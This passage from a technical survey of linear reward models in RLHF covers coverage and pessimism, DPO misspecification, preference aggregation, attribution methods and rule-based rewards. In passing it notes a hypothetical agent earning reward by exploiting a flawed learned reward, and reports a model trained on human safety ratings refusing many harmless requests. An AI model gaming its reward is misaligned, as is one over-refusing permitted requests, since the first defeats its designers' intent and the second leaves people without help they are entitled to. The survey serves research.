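Suppose people compare A with B thousands of times, but compare B with C only once. The comparisons of A with B reveal the weight on feature 2 precisely. The only evidence about feature 1 is the single comparison of B with C, and under the Bradley–Terry model there is a 27% chance that the person picks B, the worse response. The learner then gives feature 1 a positive weight and chooses A or B, both of which are worse than D by at least 1. As people compare A with B more times, ‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ goes to zero,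 because the error on feature 1 affects only one of the n comparisons, but the average loss stays at 0.1 or more for any n.

The remedy is pessimism. As in inverse reward design, the learner judges each policy by the worst weights still compatible with the data. If φ̄ is the policy's average feature vector, this comes to

ŵ·φ̄ − (error bound)·‖Σ^(−1/2)φ̄‖.

The last factor measures coverage. It is larger when the comparisons varied less often in the direction of φ̄. With 10,000 comparisons in the example, it is about 1 for D and about 100 for A, so the learner subtracts about 100 times as much from A's score as from D's. With enough data, it chooses D.

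Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic learner's shortfall from the best policy shrinks like √(d/n) if the data cover that policy well. The worst case again requires a reference point, for which they suggest the most common φ in the data. In simulations of this example with up to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic learner's shortfall shrank towards zero, while the ordinary learner kept choosing badly.

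For a language model, coverage would fail if people had compared thousands of answers about cooking but hardly any that differed in whether a drug dose was safe. A pessimistic learner would then avoid responses that depend on the poorly measured weights. But pessimism can't make up for a missing feature, because if a safe and an unsafe dose produce the same φ, the formula subtracts the same amount from both.

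The exact calculation is also impractical for a neural network that is still learning its features. Companies usually instead penalise the policy for moving away from the original language model, and Zhu and colleagues argue that their analysis gives a theoretical reason for doing so. The two penalties can differ, because a response may be common under the original model and still depend on a weight that few comparisons have tested.

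### Linear rewards in 2026

Three years later, theorists were still making the same assumption. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) call it the "widely used linear reward assumption" in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They also assume the learner already knows the true reward of every response, and ask how well a policy trained on n prompts does on new ones.

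Their policies multiply the original model's probability for each response by exp(θ·φ(x,y)) and rescale. If the true reward is θ*·φ, the gradient of the training objective is

V(θ)·(θ* − θ),

where V(θ) is the average covariance matrix of the features under the current policy. The gradient is zero only when the remaining error θ* − θ lies in directions along which the features don't vary in training. With a nonlinear reward, there need not be any θ* for this formula to point to.

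From this, they show that the policy's shortfall on new prompts shrinks like 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. The result requires a different kind of feature coverage from Zhu and colleagues'. For every possible prompt and response, the directions that appear in training must account for all of φ except a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. This assumption is demanding when the rare prompts are the dangerous ones. A training set of 100,000 prompts probably contains no example of a request that occurs once in ten million, but the assumption must hold for that request too.

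Li and colleagues call their bound dimension-free because d doesn't appear in it. But the bound still depends on dimension through its constant, which grows as the smallest positive eigenvalue of V shrinks. That eigenvalue is the variance of the features in the direction where they vary least. If the features have bounded length and vary in k directions, it is at most 1/k of the total variance, so the bound grows at least as fast as √(k/n). The result can therefore improve on √(d/n) only if the activations vary in far fewer than d directions.

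The paper acknowledges its main weakness. If people's preferences are complex and nonlinear, the bounds "may not fully capture the risks", and relying on them in safety-critical areas could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, use a linear reward for the more practical purpose of protecting private information that comparisons can contain, such as a user's question about a diagnosis. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the probabilities of a training procedure's possible outputs, usually by adding noise to each update. Choosing the amount of noise requires knowing how large a single record's effect can be.

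If the activations are frozen and have length at most L, the gradient from one comparison has length at most 2L, because it is a number between 0 and 1 times the difference between two activation vectors. Training a policy directly puts no such natural limit on the gradient, which includes a division by the probability of the response, and that probability can be close to zero. Engineers can cap large gradients, but this distorts the training.

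The privacy guarantee holds whether or not the true reward is linear. The guarantee about the quality of the resulting policy does need linearity. Apart from constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

η·( d/n + d/(n²ε²) ),

where η controls how far the policy may move from the original model and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The first term is the ordinary cost of limited data, and the second is the extra cost of privacy. The first is d/n instead of √(d/n) because this objective penalises movement away from the original model. Small errors in the reward then cost an amount proportional to their square.

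Cho and Sun call linear realizability "standard" and justify it by the common practice of building a reward model that "freezes a pretrained backbone and learns a lightweight head". This practice is a good reason to study linear heads, but it isn't evidence that the true reward is linear in the frozen activations. Freezing the backbone limits what the learner can represent without changing what people want. If anything, it makes misspecification more likely, because the network can no longer learn features that the backbone lacks.

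They also call the linear model a "natural approximation", but the theorem requires it to be exact. If even the best available weights give scores that are wrong by up to e for some responses, choosing the highest-scoring response can lose up to 2e in reward, however large n is, as in the earlier bound for a single step. The approximation would be harmless if e were small, but freezing a network does not show that it is.

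In an experiment with a language model, they froze Gemma-2B-IT, a small open model from Google, and trained a linear head on 32,000 comparisons from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. On 8,000 new comparisons, the head picked the response that people had preferred 58.9% of the time with ε = 0.5 and 59.7% with ε = 2, compared with 50% for guessing.

Cho and Sun suggest that accuracy barely improved with weaker privacy because the frozen features impose a ceiling. This is plausible, but their formula predicts nearly flat accuracy even without a ceiling. With 32,000 comparisons and ε = 0.5, the privacy term is only 1/8,000 of the other term, so privacy would hardly matter even if the features were perfect. Accuracy could be limited by missing features, too little data for the number of activations, or disagreement among annotators. Training the whole network on the same comparisons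 would help distinguish these causes. The result shows only that a linear probe can extract some information about preferences from this model, a much weaker claim than realizability.

### When the policy cannot express the reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual objective for the policy, which is a high reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the original policy π₀. If the policy can assign any probabilities at all, the best one is

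π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO therefore replaces the reward with β log(π/π₀) and trains the policy directly on people's choices.

A real language model can't represent every possible assignment of probabilities to responses, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyzes the case where no policy the model can represent corresponds to the true reward. DPO then finds the reward that best predicts people's choices among those that do correspond to such a policy, weighting each pair of responses by how often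 people compared it.

Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. At the start θ is 0, so all three are equally likely. Apart from a constant, the reward that this policy expresses is

βθ for A, −βθ for B, and 0 for C.

This is a linear reward in one known feature, with values of 1, −1 and 0. It always places C halfway between A and B, although C is the worst.

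Suppose almost all the comparisons are between A and C. People prefer A by a reward difference of 1, so DPO sets βθ close to 1. This raises the probability of A but lowers that of B, the best response. For β = 1, the policies are as follows.

| Policy | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons A with C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
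| DPO, equal numbers of all three comparisons | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |

In both DPO rows, the data are unlimited and people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The rows differ only in which pairs people compared. The delivery robot example had the same problem, where the fitted weight on *fast* changed sign with the share of fragile parcels in the data.

A separate reward model with one score for each response would learn the right order, and training the same one-parameter policy on it would increase the average reward. In this comparison, Gopalan and colleagues assume that the two-stage method has an accurate reward model. If that model is a linear head on frozen activations and the activations lack something people care about, the first stage is misspecified instead.

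Their fix, AuxDPO, adds an extra number to the reward of each response in the training data. A penalty steers these numbers towards combinations that would give the policy no reason to change. In the example, subtracting 1 from every reward leaves 1, 2 and 0, which split into

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

The policy can represent the first part, which favours B over A. The extra numbers account for the second part, which raises A and B equally and so, for small changes, does not change θ. Gopalan and colleagues prove that for large β, which keeps the policy close to the original, this gives approximately the same policy as the two-stage method with the true reward.

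They also trained language models on a general preference dataset and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% correctly before this training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO also beat DPO on both benchmarks with two smaller models. Nobody knows the true reward behind these datasets, so we can't tell from these experiments how much of the improvement comes from correcting misspecification and how much from extra freedom to fit the data.

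## Combining many people's preferences in one linear reward, 2024 to 2026

The guarantee for frozen activations assumes a single true weight vector w* and treats disagreement between people as random error. This is reasonable when people are checking whether a sum is correct. But if some people want long answers and others want short ones, no single w* describes them all. Training still returns one set of weights, so it turns conflicting preferences into one result, as an election does. Since 2024, researchers have judged this process by the standards of social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting.

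### One direction for many voters

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) introduced a model called linear social choice in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Each response is a point φ in a fixed feature space. Each person, or voter, has a weight vector v and ranks responses by v·φ, so only the direction of v affects the ranking. The learner sees everyone's rankings and must output one weight vector θ. Every voter's preferences are exactly linear in features that the learner knows, so no failure can be due to missing features.

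The combined reward is judged by two standards. Pareto optimality requires that if every voter prefers A to B, the reward ranks A above B. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some weight vector ranks every pair of responses the way most voters do, the reward gives that same ranking.

A linear reward can't produce every ranking, so researchers can't simply borrow an existing voting rule. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example of three responses whose single feature has values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can produce only two of the six possible rankings, one with a positive weight and the other with a negative weight.

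Pareto optimality is a weak requirement that all the standard voting rules meet. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Bradley–Terry training also meets it if each response's score can be set independently. At the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted win rate against a random opponent equals its actual win rate. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank responses by how often they win, as does the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. If everyone prefers A to B, then anyone who prefers B to some third response also prefers A to it, so A wins more often and gets the higher score.

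Ge and colleagues proved that this guarantee fails when the reward has to be a weighted sum. For Bradley–Terry training, and for a wide class of other convex losses, there are examples in which the best-fitting weights rank B above A although every voter prefers A. The same examples violate majority consistency. Any one voter's own weight vector would rank A above B, but minimising the loss selects different weights.

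### Why the long comparison wins

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show the cause with a single voter. The voter's weights are (ε, 1), the responses are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 0) and C = (−δ, δ), and the learner's weights must have length 1. For illustration, the first feature could be how detailed an answer is and the second how safe it is. If ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the voter cares twice as much about safety as about detail, and scores A at 0.5, C at 0.05 and B at 0.

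The learner ranks C above B only if it gives safety more weight than detail, because θ·(C − B) = 0.1(θ₂ − θ₁). Minimising the loss gives weights of about 0.998 on detail and 0.055 on safety.

| Comparison | Distance in feature space | Loss with fitted weights | Loss with voter's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 1.00 | 0.314 | 0.494 |
| A preferred to C | 1.10 | 0.289 | 0.512 |
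| C preferred to B | 0.14 | 0.741 | 0.671 |
| Total | | 1.344 | 1.677 |

The loss depends on reward differences, which can be large when responses have very different features. A is much more detailed than B and C, so a reward that puts almost all its weight on detail agrees with the voter by a wide margin on both comparisons involving A. Switching to the voter's own direction would increase the loss on those two comparisons by 0.40 and reduce it by only 0.07 on the comparison between B and C. The fitted reward therefore ranks B above C, even though C is slightly safer and the only voter prefers it.

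Without the limit on length, the learner could copy the voter's direction and scale up the weights until all three losses were close to zero. With several voters, disagreement keeps the weights small. If some people prefer A to B and others prefer B to A, a large reward difference either way produces a high loss on the choices of those who prefer the other option.

A smaller version of Ge and colleagues' construction shows this. Suppose responses are described by their detail and safety, and two thirds of the voters have weights (1, 3) on these features while one third have weights (−1, 0). The responses are (2, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.005). Everyone prefers the fourth response to the third, the majority because it is safer and the minority because it has less detail. Bradley–Terry training, with no limit on the length of the weight vector, gives weights of about 0.34 and 0.19. The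 third response then scores 0 and the fourth about −0.002, so the learned reward ranks them in the wrong order.

The error is tiny because the two responses are so close together, but it could still matter. Two answers that differ by one digit in a drug dose may have very similar activations. Halpern and colleagues also point out that when training pushes a policy hard towards high rewards, even a small gap can shift a lot of probability.

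### More flexible rewards and more even data

A more flexible reward doesn't restore the guarantee. Hollender and Kraiczy kept each voter's reward linear but let the trained reward be any polynomial up to some fixed degree. For every degree, they constructed an example with three voters in which the trained reward contradicts a unanimous preference. Four responses are enough to construct the example for a linear reward, and eight are enough for a quadratic one.

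They place all but one of the responses so that a simple linear function is the only polynomial of the allowed degree that achieves the lowest possible loss. They put the last response right next to one of the others, on the side that every voter prefers but the function scores lower. If the gap is small enough, adding this response barely changes the fitted function, which still scores the last response below its neighbor.

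They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, for any fixed width of at least two and a suitable cap on the size of the weights. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers of fixed size. But each example is built for a model of one particular size, and a larger model could get it right. The theorems show that no fixed size is guaranteed to avoid this mistake, but they don't show that large networks often make it.

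Changing the comparisons works better, at least in an ideal case. A linear voter's choice between two responses depends only on the direction from one to the other, but the loss also depends on how far apart they are and how often similar comparisons occur. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the fitted linear reward respects every unanimous preference, even between responses that nobody compared, if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly, every compared pair is the same distance apart, and at least two voters' weights point in different directions. Each voter's loss then depends only on the length of the reward's weights and the angle between them and the voter's weights. If the reward contradicted a unanimous preference, rotating its weights in some direction would reduce the angle to every voter's weights and lower the total loss, so the original weights couldn't have been the best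 fit.

It is easy to make the lengths equal by dividing each difference between two responses by its length. This matters because Pareto optimality can fail even when the directions are uniform, if the length varies with the direction. Uniform directions are much harder to get in a space with thousands of dimensions, and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting more.

Majority consistency can fail even with ideal data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here. If 51% of voters share one direction and 49% share another, majority consistency requires the reward to match the 51% exactly, though a compromise might be better.

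All of this assumes linear voters. Hollender and Kraiczy justify that assumption with the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions in their activation space. The voters they have in mind are written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares responses according to principles such as harmlessness. If a network represents toxicity as a direction, "prefer the less toxic response" is a linear voter, and a Pareto failure means that a less helpful and more toxic response can get the higher reward. The hypothesis gives much weaker support for treating a whole person as a direction, because what a person wants can depend on how concepts combine. For example, someone may want a detailed answer about baking but not about poison.

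### Rules that respect unanimous preferences

One possible fix is to train only on which response the majority prefers in each pair. Ge and colleagues show that this ensures majority consistency. But they prove that any linear rule using only this information sometimes violates Pareto optimality, because the information doesn't distinguish a bare majority from unanimity.

Their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, uses both kinds of information. A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats by majority vote. The rule allows only weights that respect every unanimous preference. Of the responses that such weights can rank first, it picks the one with the highest Copeland score. It then fills second place in the same way, given the first, and continues down the list. The result satisfies both standards, and a computer can find it by solving a series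 of small linear programs. However, the rule requires the majority and unanimous preferences for every pair of responses. If the voters' own rewards aren't linear, there may be no weights that respect every unanimous preference, and the rule then returns nothing.

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that each voter's reward is linear. They give each response c its own correction s_c, so its reward is θ·φ(c) + s_c. A linear program finds the smallest total correction that makes the reward respect all unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as it can keep after breaking any cycles. They also point out a correctable error in the proof of Ge and colleagues' main theorem.

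They also give an exact test for whether a linear reward could do this without corrections. For each preference, the test subtracts the features of the rejected response from those of the preferred one. No weights fit all the preferences if and only if these differences can be multiplied by non-negative numbers, not all zero, so that they add up to zero. The delivery robot's owner prefers fast to slow for ordinary cargo, which gives (1, 0), and slow to fast for fragile cargo, which gives (−1, 0). These differences add up to zero, so no weights on *fast* and *fragile* fit both preferences.

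New responses have no corrections, so their reward has to depend on θ alone. A second program therefore also penalises θ for falling short on any of the preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues tested this program on data in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. They used 500 groups at a time and 768 features from a frozen text encoder.

| Preferences that θ reverses | Linear Bradley–Terry | Nasipuri and colleagues |
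|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The first row shows that Pareto failures occur with real preferences, and that some weights avoid most of them. The large gap in the other rows is less impressive because the researchers counted reversals among the same preferences they had used to fit θ, and 768 weights is a lot for fitting 500 short rankings. Their program also optimizes directly for the majority's preferences, whereas Bradley–Terry training fits every individual vote. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well either method ranks new statements.

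### What linear voters make possible

Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. B may have the higher average utility, but votes between A and B can't reveal this, while votes on other pairs can if each voter's utility is linear in known features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove that one comparison per voter is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. They assume that all voters' weight vectors have length 1, and that for any direction in feature space, the learner can find two responses whose features differ in that direction.

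Linearity makes the average utility of a response equal to v̄·φ, where v̄ is the average of the voters' weight vectors, so the learner needs only v̄. The learner can estimate the direction of v̄ by asking each voter about a random direction, reversing it if the voter dislikes it, and averaging the results. The directions liked by a voter with weight vector v fill the half of the space centred on v, so they average out to a multiple of v. Over many voters, the average is the same multiple of v̄.

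If each voter answers only one comparison, the answers can't show how divided voters are. Suppose half the voters care only about getting more detail and the other half only about getting less. Almost every question then splits them evenly, as it would if half wanted only more safety and half only less. Asking each voter a second question distinguishes the two cases, because in the first case people who chose the more detailed answer once will do so again. Two comparisons per voter are enough to identify the whole distribution of weight vectors, so a learner can also look for responses that few people dislike.

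### Richer features can expose a cycle

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study rewards r = g(φ), where g can be any function of the features, linear or not. Let p be the share of people who prefer one response to another, and let p_φ be the average of p over all pairs with the same features as that pair. The excess loss, compared with predicting every p exactly, is the average of

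KL(p ‖ p_φ) + KL(p_φ ‖ σ(Δr)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and σ(Δr) is the Bradley–Terry probability for the reward difference Δr. The first term, the embedding loss, comes from giving different responses the same features. The second, the agreement cost, arises when no single set of scores matches the preferences that remain.

In their example, three responses have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two thirds of people prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. Such cycles can occur even when each person's own ranking is consistent. If φ contains only the first feature, the first and third responses have the same value, and all the excess loss is embedding loss. With both features, the embedding loss is zero, but a perfect fit is still impossible. Each response's reward would have to exceed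 the next one's by ln 2, and reward differences around a cycle always add up to zero. The best reward gives all three responses the same score, and all the excess loss is agreement cost. In both cases, the excess loss is about 0.057 per comparison.

Dong and colleagues conclude that the richest features may not be the best. They tested this on synthetic preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers. As they added dimensions to the features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

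However, adding features can't raise the lowest achievable total loss, because a learner can ignore the new features and keep its old reward. The rise at higher dimensions must have another cause, such as incomplete fitting. In the experiments with direct preference optimization, the researchers kept the policy fixed instead of refitting it for each set of features. The decomposition does show that a cycle in the preferences leaves some loss that no additional feature can remove.

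Dong and colleagues also analyse training the features and the reward together as the responses shift towards those with high rewards. Neither term has to fall from one round to the next, and the process settles only when the remaining responses all have the same reward. In a synthetic test, the total excess loss rose over ten rounds. Their model omits the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model, so ordinary training may behave differently.

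A method that doesn't use scores can avoid the problem. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy directly on the share of people who prefer one response to the other in each pair. When preferences form a cycle, the policy can choose among the three responses at random.

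## Explaining and building reward scores as sums of named parts, 2016 to 2026

If a reward model scores an answer at 4.2, nobody can tell from the number whether the points came from accuracy, politeness or length. Attribution methods try to find out by dividing the finished score among the model's inputs, as if the model were a weighted sum. Since 2024, researchers have also built scores as weighted sums from the start, using written criteria that a language model checks. This has brought linear rewards in known features back into the training of large models.

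### Three ways to divide up a score

Let f(x) be a model's score for an input x with several features. An attribution method gives each feature j a number aⱼ, its share of the score.

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour near x. In a common version, it samples inputs X close to x and finds the weights that minimise

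E[ (f(X) − a₀ − a·X)² ] + λ‖a‖²,

where the last term keeps the weights small.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, instead makes the shares add up to the score:

f(x) = a₀ + a₁ + … + a_M,

where a₀ is the average score on a set of reference inputs called the baseline. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) sets out their argument for one particular division. They require that the shares add up, that a missing feature gets nothing, and that a feature's share never falls when a change to the model leaves its contribution the same or larger. Only the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the winnings of a team, meets all three requirements. As *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) explains, it adds the features one at a time in random order and averages the change in score when each one arrives:

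aⱼ = average over orders of [ v(S and j) − v(S) ],

where S is the set of features that arrived before j, and v(S) is the score with only those features present.

Integrated gradients, a 2017 method by Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan, moves in a straight line from a baseline input b to x and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way:

aⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ( b + t(x − b) ) dt.

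If the model is a weighted sum w·x, all three methods recover it. LIME returns the weights wⱼ, slightly shrunk by the penalty, and the other two return wⱼ times the feature's difference from the baseline.

The delivery robot's reward, *fast* − 6 × *fast* × *fragile*, is not a weighted sum of *fast* and *fragile*. In the example used here, a fast delivery of fragile cargo has a reward of −5, and the baseline is a slow delivery of ordinary cargo. Both features can take values between 0 and 1 where a method needs them.

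| Feature | LIME, close to x and without the penalty | Shapley value and integrated gradients | What the feature really adds, given the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fast* | −5 | −2 | −5 |
| *Fragile* | −6 | −3 | −6 |
| Total | −11 | −5 | |

LIME's numbers give the correct effect of slowing the robot down or changing the cargo, but they add up to −11, more than twice the actual loss. The Shapley values add up to the actual loss, but they give a gain of 2 for slowing down when the true gain is 5. No pair of numbers can both match the effect of each change and add up to the actual loss, because the damage from combining speed and fragile cargo disappears if either one is removed.

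### When both features are needed and when either is enough

Suppose one reward model gives a medical answer one point only if the answer names the drug and states the dose. Another gives one point if the answer does either. An answer that does both scores 1 under each model.

| | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither, one or both | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Shapley value of each feature | ½ | ½ |
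| Change in score if one is removed | −1 | 0 |

In the first model, a feature raises the score by 1 only if it is added second, and in the other model only if it is added first. The averages are the same, so someone who sees only the Shapley values can't tell whether deleting the dose would lower the score by 1 or leave it unchanged.

Adding a number for the pair of features distinguishes the two cases. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes the interaction between two features as their joint value minus the sum of their separate values. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 when both features are needed and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 when either is enough. For the delivery robot, it is −5 − 1 − 0 = −6, which is the weight on the product feature that made the robot's reward linear.

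### Why attributions can fail to predict behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of failure extends to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to features add up to the difference between the model's score and its average score on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

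The theorem further assumes that the feature varies continuously around x and that part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. It also requires the possible models to include ones that can behave in any given way near x and continue in straight-line pieces further away, as ordinary neural networks can.

A hypothetical reward model that scores answers only by length illustrates the proof. It gives an empty answer, the baseline, a score of 0 and a 500-word answer a score of 5. In one version of the model, the score rises steadily with length, even past 500 words. In another, it peaks at 6 for a 400-word answer and is still falling at 500 words. Any complete method must attribute 5 points to length in both versions, yet adding ten words to the 500-word answer raises its score in the first and lowers it in the second.

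More formally, take any two behaviours near x, such as rising and falling, and any rule that uses only the attributions to guess which one a model has. Let p be the rule's lowest chance of being right across all the models that rise, and q its lowest chance across all those that fall. The theorem says that

p + q ≤ 1,

and someone who flips a coin without looking at the attributions already achieves 1.

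Training may not produce such worst-case models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

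Another possible reply is that attributions are meant for a different question. In the length example, 5 is exactly what the 500-word answer gained over an empty one. The arithmetic is right, but someone checking a reward model for a bias towards long answers usually wants to know what a policy would gain by writing more. The reliable way to find out is to change the input and run the model again, but guarantees require many runs. In an example with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 runs to detect a small dependence with over 90% probability.

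*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose detail and length nearly always rise together, and one reward model relies on detail while another, equally accurate, relies on length. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it isn't stable. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features unranked, which makes it incomplete.

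### What attribution found in learned rewards

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell applied attribution to neural network rewards, which as far as they knew nobody had done before. They trained the networks directly on the true reward, which is easier than learning from people.

In one test, an agent in a small grid earned 1 for reaching a goal square, which appeared in one of two corners. The reward network took as input a picture from before each move and one from after it. A map of its gradients showed that it relied almost entirely on the picture after the move, although the environment's code used both. The researchers guessed that the network's output depended on whether a goal was visible, since the agent hides the goal by standing on it. They confirmed this with handmade pictures. With no goal in the picture, the network gave a reward of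 about 1. With two goals and the agent on one of them, it gave about 0, and with many goals the reward was negative.

In the video game Seaquest, the learned reward depended most consistently on the score display. The network could detect changes in the displayed score, so it didn't need to learn anything about the game. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to help, and the network relied on the ball instead.

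Michaud and colleagues made these discoveries by computing plain gradients, blurring parts of the image, and testing handmade inputs. They also tried integrated gradients and Shapley values but found that both performed poorly.

Knowing what a reward depends on isn't enough to tell whether a policy trained on it will misbehave. When the researchers put goals in both corners, the network's rewards were badly wrong, but a policy trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The flaw would become serious if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would then earn its reward by going to that object. Reward shaping also makes rewards harder to interpret, because it changes their values without changing which policy is best. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) therefore converts learned rewards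 into simpler equivalents before plotting them, and finds that this often makes them much easier to understand.

A language reward model's score w·φ can also be split into one term for each layer, because the activations that its linear head reads are the sum of what each layer has added, apart from a final rescaling. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, tracks how a preference between two answers builds up across the layers. In a 32-layer model called Skywork, the difference in score reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network, whether the answers differed in helpfulness or in some other quality. This shows where in the network the preference forms, but not which properties of an answer, such as accuracy or length, the model is rewarding.

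### OpenAI's rules for refusing

A designer can avoid having to explain a score by building it from named parts. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, did this at OpenAI to teach models when and how to refuse. They started with a reward model r trained only on helpfulness and added a weighted sum:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) + w₁φ₁(x,y) + … + w_Nφ_N(x,y).

Most of the features are a language model's estimates of the probability that a statement about the answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental", is true. The remaining features are classes such as "ideal" and "unacceptable", whose probabilities are calculated by multiplying those of the relevant statements. An ideal refusal, for example, declines the request, isn't judgmental and contains nothing disallowed. The designers thus supplied the interactions themselves, like the *fast* × *fragile*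 feature that repaired the delivery robot's reward. They also used separate lists of 18 to 23 features for requests that the model should answer, refuse firmly or decline gently, because even a well-written refusal is an unacceptable reply to a question about the capital of France.

To fit the weights, they generated answers of known quality and minimised the average of

max( 0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer) ),

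which is zero once every better answer leads by at least 1. With so few weights, this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The human contribution was 518 labelled answers, which the researchers used to tune the instructions for the grading model. Members of the team then rated the trained models without knowing which was which.

| Training | Answers with no unsafe content | Safe requests answered | Combined score |
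|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Training with human ratings made the model safer but led it to refuse many harmless requests. Training with rules avoided most of those refusals. Its lead over training for helpfulness only was small here but larger on a set of real unsafe prompts, where a separate moderation model passed 96% of the answers, compared with 74% for helpfulness only.

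The exact weights mattered little. In tests on a smaller model, fitted weights gave a combined score of 94.1, while two hand-chosen sets gave 93.1 and 92.9, and the margins of error were nearly as large as the differences. The size of the grading model mattered much more. The smallest judged 44% of the statements correctly and the largest 94%. In 2004 a designer could have listed "judgmental" as a feature but had no program that could compute it. Large language models have made far more features computable, but each of these features is a learned model that can be wrong.

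Mu and colleagues note that the method suits behaviour that breaks down into clear rules, and would be harder to apply to something like essay quality.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

Safety should count for a lot when someone asks about explosives and for very little when someone asks for help with algebra. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model, ArmoRM, whose weights change with the prompt. It first predicts 19 ratings of an answer, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, each of them a weighted sum of frozen activations. A small network called a gate then reads the prompt x and chooses how much each rating counts:

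R(x,y) = Σ gᵢ(x)·( rᵢ(x,y) − λᵢ·r_verbose(x,y) ).

The gate's weights gᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1. The researchers corrected for verbosity because most of the ratings rose with an answer's length. They chose each λᵢ so that the corrected rating was uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset, though a correlation can remain for particular kinds of prompt.

For any single prompt, ArmoRM's score is still a weighted sum of named ratings, so a user can see why one answer scored higher than another. Because the weights change with the prompt, the score can also represent interactions that fixed weights can't. If the delivery robot's cargo were the prompt, a gate could make speed count less for glassware. But because no weight gᵢ can be negative, the gate couldn't make speed count against a delivery unless slowness were also one of the named ratings. Keeney's utility independence has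 the same limit, since it lets an attribute's importance vary but not whether more of it is better or worse.

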